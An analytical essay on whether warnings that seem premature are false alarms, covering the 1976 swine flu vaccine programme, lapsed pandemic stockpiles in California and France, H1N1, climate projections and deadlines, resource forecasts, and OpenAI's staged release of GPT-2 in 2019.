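In February 1976 laboratories found an unfamiliar flu virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of the response, as Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency in charge. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits. Most cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, and investigators found none outside the base. But people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters. Restarting production after that would take several months.

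In March Sencer recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population, arguing that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress voted $137 million. Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but nobody found the virus outside Fort Dix.

Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 cases. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. A new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977 and later commissioned an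 inquiry.

In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticized Sencer for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it. Only production had a deadline, because manufacturers needed roosters to fertilize the eggs in which the vaccine was grown. In the chapter *Reflections*, they suggested that the government could have stored the vaccine and started mass vaccination only after "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sencer was proud of refusing to estimate the probability of a pandemic. When no new cases had appeared by July, Ford's advisers could say only that a pandemic was still possible and that they didn't know how likely it was, which gave Ford no reason to reconsider.

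However, flu might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who developed the vaccine strain, still defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but that looks optimistic. The real programme reached 4.5 million people a week, and at that rate, vaccinating the whole population of about 218 million would have taken 11 months. Fear would have brought people in faster, but for the plan to work, vaccination would still have had to begin after only a small outbreak, with clinics ready beforehand.

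If waiting had been impossible, vaccinating everyone could have been right even with a small chance of a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one person in 2,000, and the vaccine would have prevented all those deaths. Even counting every case of Guillain-Barré as a death, vaccination would on average have saved more people than it harmed if the chance of a pandemic was above 2 percent. Storing the vaccine until a pandemic began would have kept much of that benefit and avoided the harm if none came.

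Neustadt and Fineberg found that health authorities steadily lost credibility during the programme. The pandemic's failure to arrive was only one possible reason. Newspapers wrongly gave the cost as $1.9 billion, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their legal liability. That refusal made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine, and the side effect then gave them a real reason for distrust.

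Sencer's fear about the Fort Dix strain proved unfounded. The broader forecast of another flu pandemic was right but too early. Kilbourne wrote in 1976 that pandemics came every 11 years, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare one until 33 years later.

### California's mobile hospitals

By 2005 a bird flu strain called H5N1 was killing people in Asia, and governments feared it would start to spread between humans. California bought 50 million masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each for about $200 million, according to Good Morning America. The hospitals cost $18.3 million. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that the state also paid $1.7 million a year to refresh their supplies and keep workers available to set them up in less than three days.

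Upkeep for the whole programme cost about $5.8 million a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Q&A*, or 3 percent of its setup cost. But the state had a $26 billion deficit, and the hospitals had not been needed for a pandemic or great earthquake, so it cut the funding in 2011. A legislator warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because staff would first have to recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines.

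Officials then looked for ways to get rid of what they had bought, and considered shipping the hospitals to Haiti. In 2012 the state stopped paying to store a stock of disaster supplies that had cost $139.2 million, and asked local health departments to find room for it before it was sold or thrown away. The University of California, San Francisco took in two sets, each with enough equipment to treat 50 patients for one to two weeks (UCSF, 2012). Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals no funds available* (2013) reports that the head of the state's emergency medical agency had been "scraping together funds" for two years. The agency had moved Southern California's only mobile hospital to the north to save money.

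When Covid-19 reached California in 2020, the state had already given away its ventilators, and journalists were trying to find out where they had gone. Ghilarducci (2020), in *Reviewing Federal and State Pandemic Supply Preparedness and Response*, told Congress that the state had released 21 million N95 masks from its reserves, some of them past their expiry date. Many of the masks supplied by the federal stockpile had also expired, and every ventilator it sent to Los Angeles County needed repair.

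The mobile hospitals turned out to be useful. ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California* describes how officials divided them up and sent the tents to overcrowded hospitals, some of which nearly doubled their emergency space. Maintaining the full programme from 2011 to 2020 would have cost about $52 million at the old rate, though that rate may not include replacing expired masks. California spent $15.6 billion on its direct response to the pandemic. The lost supplies would have covered their upkeep by saving only a third of 1 percent of that, but nobody has shown how much they would have saved.

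The people who bought the supplies in 2006 were preparing for H5N1 flu. Ventilators, masks and beds are useful in outbreaks of many viruses, so the purchases were still suitable for a coronavirus 14 years later, whereas a stock of H5N1 vaccine would have been no use.

### The declaration of 2009

On 11 June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu that had emerged in Mexico. The virus spread worldwide but was mild in most people. Later estimates of the death toll range from about 150,000 to 575,000, roughly as many as in an ordinary flu season, though more of the dead were young. WHO was right that the virus would spread, but many people took the word "pandemic" to mean that it would also be severe.

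Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of H1N1 under pressure from drug companies. ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, traces this charge partly to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story instead blamed rigid planning. They argued that WHO had recently dropped the requirement that a pandemic cause severe disease, and that H1N1 met only the new definition.

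WHO set up an independent inquiry under Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme with Neustadt. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, a finding WHO's director-general stressed in a speech reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011). CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011) reports that the committee also rejected the charge of exaggeration. But *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reports that it called WHO's definition of a pandemic "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. Such secrecy makes suspicions of hidden interests very hard to answer.

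The confusion about severity also affected governments, because some had tied their own plans to WHO's phases. France had written its plan for H5N1, which was far deadlier than H1N1. When WHO declared phase 4, the plan transferred control from the health ministry to the interior ministry, which expected public disorder. Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister at the time, later said H1N1 had probably not justified this. A trigger based only on how far a virus has spread sets off the same measures for a mild disease as for a lethal one.

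In the preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Fineberg wrote "We were lucky this time" and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. Three years later, in CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, he judged preparations better but still inadequate. His warning, which gave no date, came true in 2020.

### France's vaccines and masks

France ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, enough to give about 47 million people two doses each. A senior member of the national audit court told parliament that the contracts were worth €712 million (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Rolande Ruellan*, 2010). The government later cancelled 50 million doses and paid €382 million. Only 5.3 million people were vaccinated, so the vaccine alone cost about €72 per person vaccinated.

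Ruellan criticized the government for placing firm orders without a clause allowing it to reduce them. In November 2009 the European Medicines Agency advised that one dose would be enough, but French officials did not start cancelling until January, and the companies kept producing in the meantime. Compensation for the cancelled doses came to €48 million, about 13 percent of their price, so a right to cancel might have been fairly cheap to negotiate in advance. But Ruellan acknowledged that governments were competing for a limited supply and that manufacturers would not promise doses to latecomers.

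France had also been storing masks. According to the Assemblée nationale, official reports from 2005 onward had found the country unprepared for a pandemic. In 2007 France created an agency to manage emergency supplies. Bachelot bought more masks during the H1N1 outbreak and says she left her successors 2.2 billion masks. People ridiculed her for the vaccine orders, and police questioned senior officials from her ministry, although the questioning had no further consequences.

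Most of France's stockpiled masks were gone by the end of 2019. In *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ*, the report of a French Senate inquiry, Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) found that the stock of FFP2 masks, the European equivalent of N95s, fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. The stock of surgical masks fell from 754 million at the end of 2017 to 100 million at the end of 2019. Rebuilding the surgical stock to a billion in October 2018 would have cost €27 million. The same masks cost €450 million during the crisis.

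These prices give a cost-loss ratio of 6 percent. Ignoring storage costs, restocking in 2018 was worth the money if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was more than 6 percent, even if the masks prevented no illness. Flu had caused four pandemics in roughly the previous hundred years, so the chance of needing masks within ten years was well above 6 percent.

The ridicule may help explain the missing masks, but Bachelot's testimony doesn't establish that it does. She told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that the attacks had been so violent that she could understand her successors' fears, and that they may have decided that doing too much was riskier than doing too little (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot*, 2020). But she had left politics in 2012 and declined to say whether budget worries had mattered.

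Deroche and colleagues traced the shortage to more ordinary decisions. A 2013 policy made employers responsible for protecting their own workers, but nobody checked that they had bought masks. The former head of the public health agency told the Assemblée nationale that many of the state's masks were more than ten years old. About 610 million failed to meet a quality standard introduced in 2014. The director-general of health then ordered only 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if the budget allowed, and did not inform the minister. The former agency head also thought many decision makers doubted that masks were useful for the general public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. Ridicule may have made these choices easier to defend, but officials who had such doubts would have had a reason to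 let the stock shrink even if nobody had laughed at Bachelot.

### Did the French stop trusting vaccines?

In French national surveys, the share of adults opposed to vaccination in general rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010. Among elderly people and others at high risk, the seasonal flu vaccination rate fell from about 60 percent in the winter of 2009–10 to 46 percent five years later.

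The timing fits a cry-wolf effect, but other things happened in the same years. Bachelot points to an anti-vaccine movement that was already strong. The government had vaccinated people in special centres, partly because the doses came in packs of 500, which left many family doctors out of the campaign. Researchers later linked Pandemrix, the vaccine France had ordered most of, to rare cases of narcolepsy. In 2010 the country also learned that Mediator, a widely prescribed diabetes drug, had been damaging patients' hearts for decades.

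Britain went through the same mild pandemic and, by Bachelot's account, ordered 130 million doses, but flu vaccination among people over 65 in England stayed between 72 and 74 percent over the same five years. Buying too much vaccine for a mild pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the French decline by itself. The scandal over the purchase may have contributed, because Bachelot says no other country had one.

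The Covid-19 vaccination rate doesn't settle the question either. More than 90 percent of French adults had been vaccinated by early 2022, despite widespread reluctance in late 2020. But by then the government required a health pass for cafés and long-distance trains, and vaccination was the easiest way to get one, so the figure doesn't measure how many people had regained their trust.

### How readiness decays

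California and France both lost their preparations through readiness decay, the gradual loss of stock, funding and staff. To see how this affects the money already spent, suppose a government buys a stockpile for $100 million at the start of year 1. Storing it, testing it and replacing expired items costs $20 million a year. If maintenance stops, a fifth of whatever still works becomes useless each year. The pandemic comes at the end of year 12.

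| Policy | Spent before the pandemic | Stock that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Buy in year 1 and maintain throughout | $340 million | 100% |
| Buy in year 1 and stop maintenance after year 5 | $200 million | 21% |
| Buy at the start of year 11 and maintain | $140 million | 100% |
| Buy nothing | $0 | 0% |

Stopping maintenance saves $140 million, but the government then pays nearly three times as much for each item that works. Buying in year 11 is the cheapest way to be ready, but no government can plan to do that without knowing when the emergency will come. A government that buys nothing beforehand has to buy during the emergency. Buying early is cheaper if crisis prices are more than 3.4 times normal, or 4.6 times if the government could have earned 4 percent interest on the money in the meantime. French crisis prices were about 17 times normal, and emergency orders also arrive late.

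A budget official in year 6 should ignore the $200 million already spent and count the $20 million that another year of maintenance costs. If the stockpile would prevent a $500 million loss, it is worth keeping as long as the chance of a pandemic that year is above 4 percent, leaving aside the cost of replacing it later. Five quiet years are a reason to cut the money only if they have lowered that chance. If the chance is 1 percent, letting the stockpile go may be the right decision, even if a pandemic arrives in year 12. With upkeep at 3 percent of the purchase price, as in California, the threshold would fall to 0.6 percent, which makes California's decision much harder to defend.

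Some of the decay is avoidable. Ruellan told the French parliament that many medicines still work after their expiry date. The national drug agency had tested some and recommended keeping them longer, he said, but no law allowed the state to vouch for expired medicines. One proposal was to print only the date of manufacture on emergency supplies and test them every year. Governments can also keep a *rotating stock*, in which hospitals use the oldest items and buy replacements. French officials later said they had been moving to such a system, but Deroche and colleagues reply that rotation doesn't explain why the total stock collapsed.

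A reserve of medical staff is harder to maintain than a stockpile of masks. France planned a reserve of 1,000 health professionals for emergencies and another 20,000 students and retired workers as backup, but it grew slowly and officials rarely called on it. In 2016 the government merged the agency that managed the reserve and the stockpile into a larger public health body. Bachelot thinks this was a mistake, because people who handle daily business always put it ahead of planning for the distant future. California rebuilt its workforce during the emergency, expanding its roster of disaster medical staff from about 200 to 2,200 in a little over a year.

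### What happened to the money after Covid-19

American states ran out of protective equipment in 2020 and then bought far too much. *States are trashing troves of masks and protective gear*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation published by LAist, found that at least 15 states had thrown some away, including more than 18 million masks and 22 million gowns. Ohio sold 393,000 gowns for $2,451 and discarded another 7.2 million. Wisconsin legislators cut $17.2 million for a warehouse from the budget. Pennsylvania is aiming for a 15-day supply because officials doubt they can afford to keep replacing a larger one.

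Governments can also store equipment for years without deciding what it is for. Voice of San Diego's *County Spent $5.2 Million Letting Covid-Era PPE Sit in a Warehouse* (2025) reports that San Diego County looked for new owners for its masks and gowns only months before many of them expired. Some waste is compatible with good planning, since a government that never throws equipment away has probably bought too little. But if the county had given the masks to clinics a few years earlier, it could have spent the warehouse money on new ones.

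California is still better prepared than it was before the pandemic. Healthbeat's *As California taps pandemic stockpile for bird flu* (2024) reports that the state had 88 million N95 masks in late 2024 and that a law passed in 2020 requires hospitals to keep a three-month supply of protective equipment. But to help close another deficit, the state planned to cut almost $40 million over four years from a $175 million disaster stockpile budget. Campaigners had collected more than a million signatures for a tax on very high incomes to pay for pandemic prevention, but their effort collapsed after one of its main backers, the former cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted.

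### Bird flu returns

In March 2024 American scientists found dairy cattle infected with H5N1, the virus that had prompted California's purchases in 2006. California began sending masks, gloves and goggles to farms in late May, four months before its first human case. By early November it had confirmed 21 cases, with no sign of spread between people. Healthbeat reports that the state planned to equip up to 10,000 farmworkers from state and federal stockpiles. Supplies and habits left over from Covid-19, including testing wastewater for viruses, made an early response easier.

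In 2024 the federal government at first did much what Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended for 1976, ordering 4.8 million finished doses of H5 vaccine without starting to vaccinate farmworkers. That summer Finland instead offered the vaccine to about 10,000 people whose work exposed them to infected animals. A programme that small could reveal side effects before anyone needed to vaccinate millions.

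American support for these preparations then weakened. In May 2025 the health department cancelled about $766 million in contracts with the drug company Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5N1, and in July the CDC ended its H5N1 emergency response. The department said it doubted the safety of Moderna's mRNA technology, which its leaders had long distrusted, and the CDC pointed to a fall in cases, so neither decision is good evidence that people were tired of warnings. The vaccine cancellation is harder to reverse, because replacing the vaccine work would take months or years, while an emergency team can reassemble in days if cases rise again.

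## Early and dated warnings about climate and the environment

The climate warms over decades, so a warning about it can be correct long before anyone notices much harm. In June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate laboratory, told a US Senate committee he was 99 percent sure that human activity was already warming the planet. RealClimate (2018), a blog run by climate scientists, concludes that he was right. Hansen and his colleagues also published projections of warming, which researchers have since compared with observed temperatures.

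### A forecast with a mechanism

Hansen's projections came from a computer model of the climate. The results depended on how fast greenhouse gases would build up, which he couldn't know, so he ran three scenarios. Scenario A assumed very high emissions and Scenario C drastic cuts. He called Scenario B, which fell between them, "perhaps the most plausible".

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found that Hansen's Scenario B overstated the warming between 1988 and 2017 by about 54 percent. At the observed rate, the warming it projected for about 2007 took until 2017, so Hansen's early warning came true roughly ten years late.

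Much of the error came from the emissions Hansen assumed rather than his climate model. In Scenario B, *forcing* (the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system) grew 27 percent faster than it really did. Most of the excess came from methane and halocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes the ones governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by the forcing ratio of 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth too much for a given amount of forcing, a difference within the margin of error.

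Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the observed warming. Ten matched, and 14 did after correction for differences between projected and actual forcing. Of the seven that missed at first, four gave too much warming and three too little, so the modellers were not consistently exaggerating. The record is a little weaker than it looks because three of the 17 are Hansen's scenarios from one model, and some projections match only because their margins of error are wide. Several models from the 1970s were right partly because they ignored both the time the oceans take to warm and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled out.

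Because Hansen had stated his assumptions, others could tell whether an error came from his guess about emissions or his theory of the climate. But publishing three scenarios also let critics choose the worst one. Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* reports that the climatologist Patrick Michaels called the projections "an astounding failure" after showing only Scenario A, in which forcing grew almost twice as fast as it did in reality.

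### On time for the response

Whether 1988 was too early depends on how long the response takes. Peak warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people ever emit, so any temperature limit implies a *carbon budget*, the amount they can still emit before passing it. Suppose the budget equals 60 years of emissions at the present rate. People could then cut emissions steadily to zero over 120 years, because a straight-line decline uses half as much as constant emissions would over the same period. Each year of delay uses up a year of the budget and so shortens the time for the decline by two years. After 30 years of inaction, people would have 60 years to reach zero. After 45, they would have 30, which is less than the working life of many power stations.

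By this reasoning, a warning decades ahead of serious harm was about on time, but many people treated it as premature. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, thought that unequivocal detection of the human effect on climate was probably at least a decade away. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did set binding limits for rich countries, but President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, giving incomplete scientific knowledge as one of his reasons. The Paris Agreement followed in 2015, 27 years after Hansen's testimony. By then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1988.

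Doubts about timing were only part of the reason George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. He also objected to its cost and to its exemption of China and India, and those objections would have slowed action even if everyone had agreed that it was time to start.

### Forecasts with a date

Other warnings have named a year. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined forecasts of climate catastrophe. Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) reports that the study covered 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Of these, 48, or 61 percent, had expired by the end of 2020 without the predicted catastrophe. About 43 percent of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. The average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later.

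All 48 expired forecasts failed, but Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe a forecast of the apocalypse when it fails, because nobody would be left to record a success. Any list of expired forecasts would therefore contain only failures, whether or not the danger was real.

Some of the dates were deadlines for action, which are harder to score. Rode and Fischbeck call Britain's Prince Charles, now king, a serial failed forecaster because he repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted. In 2009, for example, he gave the world less than 100 months to change course. Such a deadline implies that disaster becomes unavoidable after that date but may arrive later, so the absence of disaster on that date doesn't refute the claim. But someone who then announces a later deadline has admitted that the earlier one was wrong.

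Rode and Fischbeck warn that a string of failed forecasts could make people distrust the underlying science, though they do not measure trust. They have better evidence on which forecasts people hear. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half, and forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions regularly so that the public can learn how accurate their predictions are.

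### "Twelve years left"

The best-known climate deadline began as a range of dates. In October 2018 the IPCC concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how headlines turned this range, then 12 to 34 years away, into 12 years to avoid catastrophe. The headlines kept only the earliest date and treated reaching 1.5°C as a disaster. The same report also gave another basis for 2030, finding that emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by then to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. That made 2030 a date for checking progress rather than one when anything in particular would happen to the climate.

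Asayama and colleagues make several arguments against climate deadlines. Politicians may find ways to extend a deadline instead of meeting it, such as letting temperatures pass the limit temporarily or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which cools the planet but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. They could also use an emergency to justify authoritarian rule. Policies designed to meet a single number may neglect fairness. A deadline also suggests that disaster will come suddenly once it passes, although most climate damage will probably come gradually or in bursts, so people may turn cynical when the date passes without disaster.

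The main defence of deadlines is that they get people to act. Asayama and colleagues concede that the 12-year deadline may have added urgency. In the months after the IPCC's October 2018 report, school strikes spread around the world and Britain's parliament declared a climate emergency. In June 2019 Britain also passed a law requiring net zero emissions by 2050, which is itself a deadline. But Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in August 2018, before the report, so the 12-year figure can't have started that movement, though it gave protesters a simple message. Nobody can say how large the protests would have been without it.

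The early end of the range looks about right, since *The hard road back from overshoot*, a 2026 feature in Nature Climate Change, describes global temperatures as already moving beyond 1.5°C. Someone who remembers "12 years to avoid catastrophe" may still consider the warning a false alarm if daily life in 2030 goes on much as before. Politicians and scientists have begun to plan for overshoot, as Asayama and colleagues expected. They might have done so without any deadline, since emissions did not fall fast enough to avoid overshoot.

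A deadline creates a further problem once it has passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature*, "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay as its three years ran out and raised the question "Now what?" Anyone who took the deadline literally had a reason to give up, although limiting warming to 1.7°C is still much better than letting it reach 2.5°C. For the 1.5°C goal, the essay's conditional forecast was nearly right. The seven would have lost nothing by also saying what people should do if they missed the date.

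### Has trust fallen?

If expired forecasts had badly damaged trust in climate science, surveys should show a decline. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 39 percent of Americans trusted climate scientists "a lot" to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The figure was 70 percent among liberal Democrats and 15 percent among conservative Republicans. Pew has asked more regularly about scientists in general. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in them was 76 percent in 2016, rose to 87 percent early in the Covid-19 pandemic, fell to 73 percent in 2023 and was back at 76 percent in 2024. Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 68 countries and found that they trusted climate scientists slightly less than other scientists.

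The most recent American figures measure belief, not trust. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, draws on a survey of 1,068 adults in April 2026. A summary with the same title by NCSE, an American science education group (2026), reports that seven in ten thought global warming was happening and about one in five thought scientists disagreed a lot about it. In 2008, the same survey series also found that about seven in ten thought it was happening.

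These figures show no sign of a large cry-wolf effect, but they can't rule out a smaller one. The world has warmed noticeably since 2008, which should have raised belief, so the nearly flat level might hide some lost trust. The gap between the parties suggests that politics matters far more than forecasting records. The tornado surveys showed that most people don't keep count of false alarms, but political opponents can do it for them, and some already use Y2K this way.

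### Remembered by the most exact number

Opponents looking for a failed prediction tend to choose the most exact or extreme figure, because it is the easiest to check. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Its main forecast was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within the next hundred years, and population and industry would probably then decline suddenly. Yet the book has a reputation for a much more exact prediction, that oil would run out by 1992.

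The oil date comes from a table of how long various minerals would last. If reserves would last s years at constant use, and use grows at a rate r, they will last

ln(1 + rs)/r years.

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known oil reserves would last 31 years at a constant rate of consumption, but 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9 percent a year. The book repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves.

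| Years until exhaustion | Known reserves, constant use | Known reserves, growing use | Five times the reserves, growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |

The table in *The Limits to Growth* was meant to show that if use kept growing, five times as much oil would last only two and a half times as long. Critics who quote 1992 as the book's date for oil running out misquote it, because they leave out the last column, which assumes five times the known reserves. The dates in that column have now passed too, in 2001 for gold, 2020 for copper and 2022 for oil. If they are read as forecasts, they were also too early, because companies kept finding more and, after the price rises of the 1970s, the world's use of oil grew more slowly than the table assumed.

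*The Limits to Growth* (1972) forecast that growth would reach the planet's limits within 100 years if trends continued, so the forecast can't be judged wrong before 2072. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared recent data with four scenarios from the book's computer model and found the closest match with two of them. One ends in collapse, while in the other new technology prevents it. The scenarios differed little before about 2020, so a good match up to then doesn't show which one the world is following.

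The biologist Paul Ehrlich put dates on his forecasts, which made them easier to refute. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed a small fraction of that number. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet that $200 worth of each would cost more in total ten years later, after inflation. The loser would pay the difference. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

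Metal prices swing too much for any single decade to settle a question about long-term scarcity, yet people often cite Ehrlich's bet as proof that warnings about scarcity are wrong. In *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin notes that economists later simulated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly six in ten. He would have won a bet that began in 2000 by a wide margin, because demand from China then drove up metal prices. Metal prices are also a poor measure of pollution or climate, which were a large part of Ehrlich's concern. But he had accepted the terms, and people remembered his clear loss more than any argument for a better measure.

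McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that researchers designed the climate scenario RCP8.5 around 2011 as the highest of four emissions paths, near the top of the range that other modellers had produced for a world without climate policy. It implied about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century. In April 2026 scientists published new scenarios, the highest of which reaches about 3.3°C, and explained that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become implausible. In May President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had neither made the scenario nor admitted anything, but scientists had helped to create the confusion by calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" in some papers.

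It is unclear how much the preparedness paradox applies here. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had been plausible in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. Detlef van Vuuren, another scientist involved, said it had never been a likely outcome. Both can be right, since preventing an unlikely disaster still has value, but then only part of the difference between 4.3°C and 3.3°C can count as harm averted. The new scenarios also dropped the most optimistic path. The lowest now peaks at about 1.7°C, and van Vuuren estimates that the world is heading for 2.5 to 3°C.

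### How often regulators act on false alarms

Famous failures don't show how often environmental warnings are wrong. The nearest thing to a count is a review of 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, written by Steffen Foss Hansen (not the climate scientist James Hansen) and Tickner and published by the European Environment Agency. Adding up their verdicts gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
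|---|---|---|
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Regulation would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four in 88 is under 5 percent, but the undecided cases make that figure uncertain. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the undecided risks proved harmless, the share would rise to 56 percent. Proving that a risk is harmless is very difficult, so many of these cases may never be decided.

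The choice of cases matters even more, since most came from four publications by critics of regulation. If even those critics' examples include few false alarms, the share among all regulations could be lower. But critics write about well-known controversies, so their lists would miss a mistaken rule that nobody noticed. The critics also dismissed some warnings early. Books published in 1994 and 1995 listed global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer as overreactions, but Hansen and Tickner class both as real risks.

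Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the review called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argues that it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published every verdict so that others could try doing so.

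A warning judged "real" may also have been exaggerated. In the 1980s many people feared that acid rain would do widespread damage to forests. A US government assessment in 1996 found that most forests showed no known harm, but that acid rain had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude. Similarly, one of the four false alarms was partly right. After a fungus ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970, officials expected it to return and had farmers plant more maize in 1971. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

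Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed events. Their evidence doesn't establish that ratio, because the agency's companion studies of missed events deliberately chose cases in which governments had ignored early warnings, and the critics had chosen cases in which they thought governments had done too much.

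## Warnings about AI from GPT-2 to 2026

Rode and Fischbeck could count failed climate forecasts because each one named a date. Many of the best-known warnings about AI don't name one. Some warnings are dated predictions of what AI will be able to do by a certain year, and they fail if the year passes without the event. Others are calls for caution, which ask for a delay or a safeguard because something might go wrong. These can be sound even if nothing happens, just as a doctor can be right to order a scan that finds no tumour.

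### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory little known outside its field, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote paragraphs of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

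OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) is more tentative than its reputation suggests. The company called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion. The announcement gives no date for any harm and does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still attribute to it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks.

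In May OpenAI switched to a *staged release*, publishing larger versions at intervals so that people could study each one before the next came out. MIT Technology Review reports that the February version was 8 percent of the full size and the next about a quarter. Meanwhile, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, several outsiders reproduced all or part of the model, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

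By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and text from a version half the size 6.72, so holding back the full model protected people very little.

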